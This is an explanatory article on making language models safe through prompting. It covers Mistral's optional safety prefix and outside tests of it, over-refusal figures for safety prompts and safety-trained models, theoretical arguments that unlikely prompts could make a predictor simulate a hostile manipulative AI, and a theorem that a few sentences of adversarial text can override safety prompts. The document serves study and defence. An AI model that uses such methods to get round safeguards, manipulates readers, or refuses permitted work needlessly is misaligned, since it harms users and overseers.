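# Safety by prompting, careless users, and the release and access practices meant to contain them

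## What it means to make a model safe by conditioning it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce dangerous text, including instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone thinking of suicide. Companies can limit this by training the model to refuse, by running a separate program that inspects the model's input and output, or by placing instructions before the conversation that tell the model how to behave. The last method is a form of conditioning, which means steering a model through its input text without changing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

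Conditioning takes few resources, and a business can fit it to its own product without training anything. But it doesn't remove any of the model's capabilities. The protection lasts only while the people who write the instructions do so carefully, and anyone with access can write different ones. How much that matters depends on how the model behaves without the instructions and on who can leave them out.

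### Conditioning and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model can be treated as a probability distribution over texts, P(X). Conditioning it means choosing some text C to put in front. Whoever does this gets samples from a different distribution, P(X | C), which covers the texts likely to follow C.

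Training changes P itself. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper, illustrates the difference with counting. A model prompted with the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. If the same model is instead fine-tuned on that list, meaning trained further on a small set of examples, it does not give a high probability to 64 straight away, though it picks up the counting if the list continues. Fine-tuning makes such lists more likely in general, whereas the prompt puts the model in the middle of one.

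The same distinction applies to safety. Let q be a dangerous question and H a harmful answer to it. A safety text C works if P(H | C, q) is much smaller than P(H | q). But C has no effect on P(H | q), which is the probability that applies to everyone who asks q without C. Safety training is meant to lower P(H | q) directly. It can fail, but where it succeeds, the protection comes with the weights and users don't have to add C to the prompt.

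### An assistant made from a prompt

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they started with the simplest method available. They took models trained only to continue text and placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before whatever the user typed. In each conversation, a person talked with a polite, helpful, accurate assistant. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before anyone had built the tests.

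None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because they continued in the character the conversations implied. The prompt raised scores on the harmlessness questions and reduced the amount of toxic text that models produced after toxic openings. Both effects were greater in larger models. With the prompt, small models got worse at coding, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got slightly better.

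The researchers then moved the prompt's effect into the weights, a procedure they named context distillation. They trained a new model p_θ to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The loss reaches zero when the new model, with no prompt, gives every text the probability that the old model gave it with the prompt. On many of the tests, though not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, so something small went missing.

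Askell and colleagues gave practical reasons for distilling: a long prompt wastes computation and uses up some of the limited text a model can process at once. But distillation also changes who has to be careful, because the developer builds the prompt's effect into the model once instead of relying on everyone who runs it to include the 14 conversations.

They did not think prompting would make a model fully safe. They warned that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate an honest assistant, so that it would imply it could book a flight when it could not.

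### Who writes the safety text, and who can change it

The most familiar kind of safety text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Its author is usually the operator, a business or developer that builds a product on another company's model. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* gives operators a sample prompt that lists things the model must not produce, from hate speech to help with malware, and includes a stock sentence for declining requests. Operators can copy, shorten or ignore the sample. Customers who use the product generally cannot edit the system prompt and may not know it exists.

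Model developers try to give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks them. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. The ranking limits what an end user can do to an operator's instructions, but it does little to limit the operator, who can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. Often the operator and the user are the same person, and the model cannot detect this.

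The ranking also works only if the model has learned to respect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a small set of hard rules from a larger set of defaults that users and operators may change. It describes the Spec as partly a target, since training can lag behind the document or generalise in unintended ways.

A safety prefix is a short standard text written by the provider. The model receives it only if the caller, meaning whoever sends the request, switches it on.

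Sometimes the precaution is in the prompt itself. A user may ask for a summary of published safety research instead of an open-ended plan. If the model is understood purely as a predictor of text, the user may also carefully choose the situation it continues from, a strategy that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines. In both cases the precaution comes only from the user, and the next user can ask for something else.

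Agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands and editing files, can also be limited by instructions written into the task. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent not to touch the customer database. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can put such rules in a file that the software loads at the start of every conversation. Anthropic tells its customers that the agent treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to set up a hook, which is a check that runs outside the model before the action. Anyone who can edit the file or write the next task can change the written limit.

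### The case of Mistral's safe_prompt

The French company Mistral AI once offered a safety prefix that is a simple example of this. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) introduced it along with a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The prefix is four sentences long. It begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and asks for useful but secure answers, free of harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. Customers using Mistral's hosted models did not have to paste it in themselves. The service put it ahead of their messages if they set an optional flag, safe_prompt, to "true", and otherwise left it out (Mistral, *Safe Prompt*).

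Jiang and colleagues reported that with the prefix the model declined all 175 of their unsafe test prompts. They gave no figure for the model without the prefix, but two outside groups did. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, gave 15 models 100 plainly dangerous requests, with and without Mistral's prefix, and had three trained annotators judge every answer. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked eight models 100 harmful "how to" questions, sampled 20 answers to each, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

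| Test | Model | Harmful answers without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | not reported | 0% |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 49% | 10% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 65% | 31% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27% | 5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-2-chat 7B | 0% | 0% |

(Vidgen and colleagues also give the 49% figure as 46% in one place.) The tests use different questions and judges, so the rows are not directly comparable, and these are small models from 2023, far behind current ones. Still, the four-sentence prefix removed most of the harmful answers in two of the four Mistral rows and about half in another, and it left few in the first row. Neither outside group found the perfect record that Mistral's own researchers had reported. The prefix made no difference on these questions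 to Meta's Llama-2-chat, which had already gone through heavy safety training.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how a safety text affects a model's internal states. Their results suggested that the text makes the model more likely to refuse, rather than helping it recognise harmful questions. Harmful and harmless questions were easy to tell apart in the internal states with no safety text present, and adding one pushed both kinds towards refusal. So the unprompted Mistral models seem to have complied with harmful questions despite having the information they needed to refuse.

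Callers who set the flag got a much safer model, though it still gave unsafe answers to a tenth of the requests in the Vidgen test. Callers who never read that page of the documentation, or read it and forgot, ran their products on the model in the "without" column. This could do real damage even if nobody meant any harm. Without safety text, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 11 of the test's 20 requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and a person in distress might well type one of those requests into an ordinary customer chatbot.

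The malicious caller left the flag off on purpose and got the same model as the careless one, without having to break any safeguard. Callers who downloaded the weights did not have to use Mistral's service at all.

Overall safety under such a scheme depends on how many callers bother. If a share s of dangerous requests arrives with the safety text, the expected rate of harmful answers is

s · P(H | C, q) + (1 − s) · P(H | q)

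With the Vidgen figures, the rate is about 14% when nine in ten requests include the text and nearly 30% when half do. This calculation assumes that people ask the same sorts of questions with and without the text, which may be too optimistic, since people who want harmful answers have a reason to leave it out.

Callers also had respectable reasons to leave out the prefix. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it lowered the model's score on MT Bench, a measure of conversational quality, from 6.84 to 6.58. Safety texts can also cause pointless refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that Meta's own safety prompt raised Llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. According to Vidgen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 recommended running it with no system prompt for this reason. A developer who deletes the safety text because customers complain about refusals is careless in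 the sense meant here, but hardly lazy or ill-meaning.

Mistral has since moved away from the prefix. In November 2024 it launched a moderation service built on a misuse classifier, a separate model that checks text for dangerous content (Mistral, 2024). The company now marks safe_prompt as deprecated and points customers to Custom Guardrails. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, these run the classifier only on the input, before it reaches the model, and block the request if the score in some category passes a threshold.

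This mechanism is stronger because a blocked request never reaches the model. The caller still controls it, declaring the guardrails in the request and setting the thresholds, and can turn a category off by setting its threshold to 1. A developer can also attach guardrails to an agent when creating it, and every later conversation with that agent inherits them. Unlike safe_prompt, this protects people who forget about safety, though a caller can still override the guardrails in a single request.

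### Careless users and malicious users

A careless user drops, changes or ignores a safety condition without intending harm, while a malicious user removes it in order to do harm. A good default may be enough to protect against careless users, because they mostly leave settings unchanged and will not spend a week looking for a way around a filter. Malicious users might, so protection against them has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

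Google Cloud similarly distinguishes system instructions, which steer the model, from safety filters, which it describes as "a barrier against motivated attack". It adds that in many situations well-crafted instructions produce safe output more often than filters do. That may well be right, and the Mistral figures show how much a short text can achieve. But the claim is about well-crafted instructions, which somebody has to write, keep in place and not trim when they get in the way.

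A single conversation can also involve both a careless operator and a malicious customer. For example, an operator might forget to include the safety text, and one customer out of thousands might ask for help with a fraud. Because the customer had no safeguard to defeat, a count of deliberate attacks on safeguards would not include this case.

So a measurement taken with the safety text in place, like the 175 refusals out of 175 that Mistral's researchers reported, is weak evidence of which protections still work when the person writing the text is careless and leaves out the safety text, rewrites it for another purpose, or keeps pressing after the model refuses. Llama-2-chat passed the easiest version of this test, giving no harmful answers with or without a safety text. But Zheng and colleagues used only 100 blunt questions, generated with an OpenAI chat model, and nobody pressed the model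 after it refused.

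## Theoretical arguments that careful conditioning does not spread with the model

Mistral's safety prefix was one fixed text that callers either sent or left out. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and four colleagues consider a more demanding kind of conditioning, in which the user must work out a suitable text for every new task. They think a badly chosen text could be catastrophic once models are powerful enough. They also expect other people to copy powerful models much more readily than the care needed to use them.

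Much of this concerns future systems, and some of it is speculative. But the reasoning about who will be careful is fairly simple and depends on weaker assumptions than the rest.

### Asking a predictor for human work

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a model trained only to continue text is a predictive model, meaning that it has an internal picture of how the world works and uses it to estimate what text would appear next. They compare the training data to the view from a camera, where the camera is the whole process by which events get written up, posted on the internet, collected and filtered. A prompt acts as an observation through that camera. The model infers what state of the world would probably have produced the observation and continues the text accordingly.

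A user can supply observations in a prompt, but not facts. If the prompt contains a news report of a scientific breakthrough, the model may predict what follows a breakthrough, or what follows a hoax. The model may also infer something the user didn't expect. Suppose the prompt shows that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one whose training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

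The wording of a prompt already made a difference with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Hubinger and colleagues gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), and it continued with a paragraph explaining that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote the opening of a report that supposedly contained the solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the best the model could do.

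They propose using such models for tasks slightly beyond what people can do now, above all AI safety research, while asking the models only for human work. Even a model that only imitated one researcher, always well rested and in a good mood, might get much more done than the real person, whose productivity varies a lot from day to day.

They insist on predicting humans because text that people write, even unusual people, is probably fairly safe to read and act on. Text from an AI system is only as safe as that system, so they consider it highly unsafe to have a model predict what an AI would say. A chatbot prompt that ends with the label "AI:" does roughly this.

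The restriction limits the model to what some group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. A model that predicts a helpful human will also claim to be human if a customer asks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answer as an AI would give it, but they admit that such patches could backfire.

### How an unlikely request can bring in a hostile AI

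A user who asks for human work can accidentally get a prediction of AI work, because the model has to infer who probably wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players were most likely two exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of research papers.

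GPT-3.5 showed a mild case of this when it wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." This is weak evidence, since OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, which might have made it more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

The danger arises when a user asks for something people are very unlikely to produce, such as a full solution to the alignment problem within a year. A good predictor has to compare how likely the different origins of such a text are. Human researchers might have been extremely lucky, or a hostile AI might already exist in secret and have published a false solution to manipulate its readers. If the second explanation is more probable, the model will output its best guess at what the hostile AI would write.

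The model only needs to give some weight to the possibility of such an AI. The AI doesn't have to exist, and the model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Following that researcher's advice would be a bad idea, even though they are only human.

A careful user has several ways to reduce the danger, and each of them has a limit:

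- The user can ask only about the near future, when there has been less time for anyone to build a hostile AI. But a breakthrough in a few months is even less likely than one in a few years, and this makes a hidden AI a better explanation for it.
- The user can include evidence of a disaster that holds back AI, such as a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive. This doesn't rule out a hostile AI that already exists, since it could fake any evidence the user puts in the prompt.
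- The developer can train the model only on older data, from a time when a secret AI was less plausible. The model then loses everything in the newer data.
- The user can split the work into many smaller and likelier requests. If each one independently has a chance p of predicting a hostile AI, the user should expect to meet one after about 1/p requests. Feeding the answers back in as new prompts is worse, because the improbabilities add up.
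- The user can ask for less. Requests beyond the model's ability add danger and don't improve the answer.

All of this depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. A user might think nuclear war is fairly likely and consider it safe to include in the prompt, while the model assigns it a lower probability than manipulation by a hidden AI. Careful conditioning, if it works at all, therefore requires a skilled user.

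### Why others would copy the model but not the care

The argument about deployment in *Conditioning Predictive Models* has four steps:

1. A leading developer trains a powerful predictive model and shows that it works.
2. Training such a model takes enormous resources, so other developers copy the method that worked. They have little reason to gamble on a different one.
3. Trying a new conditional on a finished model costs very little by comparison.
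4. So the pressure that makes developers copy the training method doesn't make them copy the leader's choice of conditionals, and some people will try others.

If several organisations are competing, one team's careful work keeps the world safe only for a short time. Other teams will soon have equally good models and may accidentally use them to predict a hostile AI.

Giving one team a monopoly on the model would not solve the problem either. A member of that team could be a careless user, someone who has access to the model but doesn't see why a question matters. They might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up stock prices for the year they plan to retire. These questions are dangerous because they concern a time decades ahead, when powerful AIs may be writing much of the available text. The answer could then be a prediction of text that a hostile AI wrote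 to manipulate its readers.

A careful conditional is only text and is also free to copy, so a leader could publish a library of safe prompts, much as Mistral published its prefix. This weakens step 4 less than it may seem to, for two reasons. Very few organisations can afford to train a powerful model, carelessly or otherwise, whereas anyone with access can write a careless prompt. The library would also cover only the questions its authors thought of, so users would have to take care again with every new question, whereas a developer has to copy a training method only once.

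Hubinger and colleagues accept that their restrictions would also make models more cumbersome to use, though they hope the burden will be small. They mention the decision transformer, a type of model that lets the user state how good an output should be. A careful user could request exactly the level the model can reach, but a careless one could easily request far more. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider this kind of model more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning when users are careless.

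On this argument, a leading developer has to use its model quickly for something that greatly reduces the danger, such as a large advance in safety research or better coordination between developers. It has to do this before less careful groups catch up, which may not take long, since the same models can also speed up ordinary AI development. Meanwhile, it has to make sure that nobody inside the organisation uses the model carelessly, even once. That takes internal coordination, from simple filters that block obviously unsafe inputs to extensive planning of tests and deployment.

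Information security also matters, because a powerful predictor is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state or terrorist group even if everyone who builds one is responsible. It has to cover knowledge of what the models can do as well as the models themselves, because other groups are more likely to build something once they learn it is possible.

Hubinger and colleagues call this "a pretty tall list of asks" and regard it as one of the largest difficulties with their approach, though they are optimistic that someone can develop safe strategies. The demands also conflict, since a team in a hurry has less time to check its prompts. An input filter that stops obviously unsafe requests probably wouldn't stop a harmless-sounding question about great-grandchildren.

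### Trading one risk for another

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written with Hubinger as mentor, Lucassen and colleagues (2022) tried to work out how much danger a careful team should accept to solve the alignment problem before someone builds a dangerous AI. The team can fail because it runs out of time, or because a drastic action of its own goes wrong ("downside risk"). Using a predictive model adds "simulation risk", the chance that the model predicts a world in which a manipulative AI controls what the team reads.

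Nobody was running simulations of this kind, so simulation risk was close to zero, and one proposal is to accept more of it in order to reduce other risks. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of running out of time and no other risks. If it can cut that to 40% by accepting a 10% simulation risk, its chance of success rises from 50% to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Further trades help until the two risks are about equal. A team might ask for a paper that trusted experts have approved, instead of acting on its own untested plan, or run several simulations in parallel to save time.

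How much simulation risk a request carries depends on how unlikely it is. Call a simulated world natural if it contains no manipulative AI, and define two probabilities:

- n is the probability, according to the model, that the world is natural before the user adds any condition.
- c is the probability that the condition comes true in a natural world.

Lucassen and colleagues assume that a manipulative AI knows what users will ask for and always arranges events to match, so that the condition holds in a manipulated world with probability 1. Bayes' rule then gives

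P(natural | condition) = P(condition | natural) · P(natural) / P(condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

The term nc covers natural worlds where the condition holds. The term 1 − n covers manipulated worlds, where it holds every time.

| Condition's probability in a natural world (c) | n = 0.9 | n = 0.99 | n = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

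With n = 0.99, a condition that has a one in ten chance of coming true leaves a 91% probability that the simulated world is natural. If the chance is one in a thousand, that probability drops to 9% and the output probably comes from a hostile AI, even though both prompts might look equally reasonable.

Under the formula, the riskier request can still be the better choice. A team whose plan has probability c of succeeding in reality does better to simulate it whenever nc / (nc + 1 − n) is greater than c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n. With n = 0.99, this holds for any plan with less than about a 99% chance of success. A team with a one-in-a-thousand plan would have a 9% chance of success if it simulated the plan and a 0.1% chance if it carried it out. This comparison treats every failure as equally bad and assumes that a natural simulation always yields a working solution. A colleague who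 typed the same prompt out of curiosity would take the same 91% risk for no important benefit.

Lucassen and colleagues turn this into a rule that users should never use a condition whose probability is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of success by some other route. With n = 0.99, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. The minimum probability is then about 1% if the alternative has even odds of success, and about 9% if leaving the model alone would turn out well nine times in ten. To apply the rule, a user has to estimate both the condition's probability under the model and the odds of success by another route, and few people will do this before typing a question.

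The formula leaves out one danger of the question about great-grandchildren. Having great-grandchildren is not unlikely, so c may be high, but the model has to predict events over several decades, and a hostile AI may come into existence during that time. Lucassen and colleagues treat this as a separate source of simulation risk. They think that simulating ten years with only weak conditions might be fine, but that simulating a thousand would probably end in a malicious output.

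The assumption that the AI always meets the condition is very strong. One commenter on the post pointed out that the AI might have to guess which condition the user would ask for. If it guesses right with probability p, the formula becomes nc / (nc + p(1 − n)). With n = 0.99, c = 0.001 and p = 0.1, the chance of a natural world rises from 9% to about 50%. The commenter suggested that users could keep p low by choosing at random among ten equally good conditions.

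A reply in the same discussion gave a reason to doubt that randomising helps. Its example has four mutually exclusive events, each with probability 1/8, any of which would serve the user's purpose. If the user picks one at random, a manipulative AI has a 1/4 chance of arranging the right one, so the condition is twice as probable in a manipulated world as in a natural one. Asking for any of the four gives the same ratio, because that condition has a natural probability of 1/2 and a manipulative AI could make it certain. The commenter accepted this and concluded that users should ask for the least specific condition that serves their purpose. But an AI that fails to anticipate the request for some other reason is still less of a threat, and Hubinger and colleagues also note that the danger falls as the AI gets worse at meeting conditions.

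Nobody can currently measure n for a model, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The more useful point is that a small prior chance of a bad source can dominate once the request is unlikely enough. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open whether any of this planning is worthwhile, because if powerful simulations are so dangerous, someone else will probably cause a disaster before the careful team gets to use its methods.

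### Unwanted behaviour as part of a mixture

The same rule of probability applies to ordinary misbehaviour, with no hostile AI in the story. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two distributions over text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone types anything, and safety training is supposed to make it small. A prompt s changes the weights according to how well each component predicts it:

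odds of P₋ after s = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 0.001, and each sentence in the prompt is ten times as probable under it as under the well-behaved component. The odds start at 1 to 999. One sentence raises its weight to about 1%, and two raise it to 9%. After three sentences, the odds are 1,000 to 999, or almost even. After five, the weight is 99%. If training had made the initial weight a thousand times smaller, a user would still need only six sentences instead of three to reach even odds.

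Wolf and colleagues prove a general result of this kind under three assumptions:

- The ill-behaved component has some weight, however small, so α is above zero.
- Its behaviour stays bad whatever the prompt. They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and they require the component's average score to stay at or below some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. When the ill-behaved component generates text, each new sentence favours it over the other component by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the probability ratio, no matter how much text has come before.

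They then show that some prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes. In the example above, β is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough. The initial weight enters only through its logarithm, and this is why making a behaviour very rare doesn't protect much against someone who supplies the right text.

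Under some additional assumptions, a second theorem shows that the amount of text needed to overcome a safety text like Mistral's prefix grows only in proportion to the safety text's length. Wolf and colleagues estimated the proportion for one behaviour, "agreeableness". Each sentence of safety text added about one and a half sentences to the length guaranteed to overcome it, plus an allowance for chance variation. Sampling many answers and returning the best one helps even less. With the tenfold figure from the example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds three sentences to the length needed.

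Prompting a model into bad behaviour is a little harder in a conversation, because any refusal becomes part of the text and favours the well-behaved component. The user then has to supply enough material to outweigh it. Someone who asks once and accepts the refusal leaves the conversation safer than it was before, but someone who keeps pressing may eventually get the model to misbehave.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a larger version of the safety-trained Meta model in the earlier comparison of safety prefixes. Nobody can extract a real ill-behaved component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the opposite of the desired behaviour and used it as a stand-in. They then gave text from this copy to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's behaviour shifted towards the copy's after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A standard safety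 prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. They roughly estimated that the initial weight of unwanted behaviours in Llama models was below one in sixty million.

They also compared the chat model with the version that had no safety training, and estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a suitable text. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, which seems right because they tested only two behaviours and used stand-ins for the components.

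These results apply more to malicious users than to careless ones. The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists and that text from the ill-behaved component tends to work as one, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary people write such text. A request for a cake recipe gives the model no evidence for bad behaviour, but a user who pastes in a long, abusive forum thread and asks for a reply may give it a lot without meaning to.

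The theorem has other limits, some of which Wolf and colleagues discuss. It doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour altogether. Its measure of behaviour covers only the next sentence, whereas real harm may depend on a whole document. It also covers only the model's own output, so it doesn't account for a misuse classifier that blocks dangerous answers. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control a model while it is running. They mean direct changes to the model's internal states, but a classifier run by the provider would serve the same purpose.

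### Whether present-day assistants are predictors

The hostile-AI argument depends on the assistant being a predictor. In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought the language models of the time were plausibly well described as predictors. They were less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. Nearly every commercial assistant goes through similar training.

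One possibility, called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that RLHF leaves the model a predictor but fixes a condition, as if the model always had an invisible prompt to continue the words of a helpful assistant. The other possibility is that the training turns the model into an agent that pursues goals of its own.

Some mathematics supports the first possibility. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. Korbak and colleagues, whose result *Conditioning Predictive Models* relies on, showed that the ideal outcome of this training is

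P*(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(r(x) / λ)

where P₀ is the original model, r(x) is the reward for the text x and λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reward playing the part of evidence. A strong penalty gives a small update, and with no penalty the update becomes infinite.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Fine-tuned models often settle on one kind of answer and stop producing others that would earn as much reward, which the formula doesn't predict. Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways training could produce an agent. It might turn the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people into the model's own decision-making. It might also produce an agent because a simple goal could be easier to encode in the weights than a complicated condition. They suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training to make an agent less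 likely.

Even if the hypothesis is true, nobody can be sure which condition training has fixed in place, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would earn the same reward. If the hypothesis is false, then according to the paper, none of its methods for making the model safe would apply.

Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then, particularly for agents that carry out long tasks. In the formula, more training with a weaker penalty means a larger update and a model that resembles the original predictor less. Heavy post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, therefore weakens the analogy. It is unclear by how much, because even a heavily trained model may still be an updated version of the original predictor in the formula's sense.

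Llama-2-chat 7B handled Zheng and colleagues' blunt questions safely without any safety text, so its training had clearly changed its default behaviour. But Wolf and colleagues got the larger version of the same model to misbehave with about three sentences. Although the two tests measured different behaviours, the results are fairly consistent, because several sentences in an ill-behaved speaker's voice are much stronger evidence of such a speaker than a blunt question is.

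Critics object more broadly that conditioning is a sound safety strategy only if the predictor view fits real models very closely, which it probably doesn't. The method is safer than ordinary training only if users understand which situation a prompt conveys, and this is hard to know. A team that keeps rewording its prompts until the answers improve is selecting on results it doesn't understand, much as in reinforcement learning. Useful assistants also have to represent themselves as AIs to some degree, which conflicts with predicting only humans. A model might infer that an AI wrote the text so far and continue it at the level of GPT-3.5.

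The critics' most practical objection is that relying on careful conditioning could delay useful help with safety research. Suppose a future model, trained by ordinary methods to do its best, could make that research ten times faster. A model used only through careful conditioning might have to be two generations larger to give the same help. Waiting for it would mean building a smarter and riskier system, and every developer would have to agree to wait.

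Defenders of the approach concede most of this for current models. They reply that developers will build larger models anyway, and that these will bring new problems, such as predictions of manipulated data and predictions that change the events they describe. They also expect ordinary training to become riskier, because a more capable model could behave well during training while pursuing other aims. They therefore consider the work worth doing as a warning about powerful predictors, whatever their use.

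This exchange makes careful conditioning look like a poor plan for making AI safe. The critics' best point also makes the problem of careless users worse, because if specialists can't tell what situation a prompt conveys to the model, a developer in a hurry can't be expected to choose a safe prompt.

If today's assistants are not predictors, the danger that an unlikely request will elicit a hostile AI mostly disappears, and Lucassen's formula does not describe these models. Agents with bad goals would be dangerous for other reasons. The mixture argument still partly applies, because a model that isn't a pure predictor can respond to the character of the text it receives, as the Llama 2 experiment suggests. Testing is needed to determine how strongly a given model responds.

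The argument about cost still holds almost unchanged. It requires only that a model's safety depends on its instructions, that writing new instructions costs little and that training a model costs a lot. All of this was true for Mistral's customers, whether or not Mistral 7B was predicting anyone. The demands on leading developers also still hold, because a colleague can give an agent a careless instruction as easily as they can ask a predictor about their great-grandchildren. But the input filters would have to detect different things, such as a task that gives the agent more access than it needs.

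## Experiments on whether safety instructions hold when users push against them

A safety instruction can stay in place for a whole conversation and still fail, because the model may do what the user asks instead. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a standard safety prompt delayed Llama 2's misbehaviour by only about one sentence. Results from later experiments on many more models range from almost total failure to almost total success.

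### Prompting compared with safety training

Some of the evidence favours written instructions. A small experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment compared two eight-billion-parameter models derived from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One had little safety training, while the other, RealSafe-R1, had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Each ran without a system prompt and then with seven system prompts built from a few sentences of general guidance, a list of eight principles and thirty lines of specific rules.

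Every version of each model received 200 harmful requests, which it should refuse, and 200 harmless ones, which it should answer. Fifty of the harmless requests were hard cases, such as a question about writing a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. With a suitable system prompt, the lightly trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests came within 5% of RealSafe's. It also refused about half as many of the hard harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the ordinary ones.

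RealSafe was a weak baseline because it refused 98 to 100% of the hard harmless requests. The two models also had different base models, Qwen and Llama, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. The experiment had only three runs, and the rates of needless refusal varied a lot. The experiment therefore shows only that a good prompt can beat one heavy-handed example of safety training.

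The lightly trained model refused far fewer harmful requests when it had no system prompt, so an operator who forgot to include one would have lost most of the benefit. The best style of prompt also depended on the model. A list of principles caused the fewest needless refusals of hard requests in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while specific rules worked better for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the system prompt for each request. The training rewarded refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to safe ones, and it penalised the network for moving too far from the operator's original prompt. Across five models, the largest increase in refusals of harmful requests was 80%. The adjusted prompt consists of numbers inside the model rather than words, so nobody can copy it into another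 product as text, and whoever hosts the model has to run the extra network.

### Keeping an agent to its job

Companies often want a model to do one job and decline everything else. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) built 21 such agents, including a bank's help desk and a medical appointment scheduler. Each agent's system prompt set out what it should answer and what it should refuse, with examples of both and rules for resisting manipulation. These prompts were more careful than many operators would write.

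Each agent received questions about its job and thousands of factual questions about other subjects. It also received disguised versions of the off-topic questions, which another model had reworded to look like part of the agent's work. If A is the share of on-topic questions the agent accepts and R is its average refusal rate on the plain and disguised off-topic questions, its score is

2AR / (A + R)

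The score is the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions an agent accepts and the share of other questions it refuses. It stays low if either share is low, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. Qwen-3 235B accepted 99% of the on-topic questions and refused 64% of the others on average, for a score of about 78%.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
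|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
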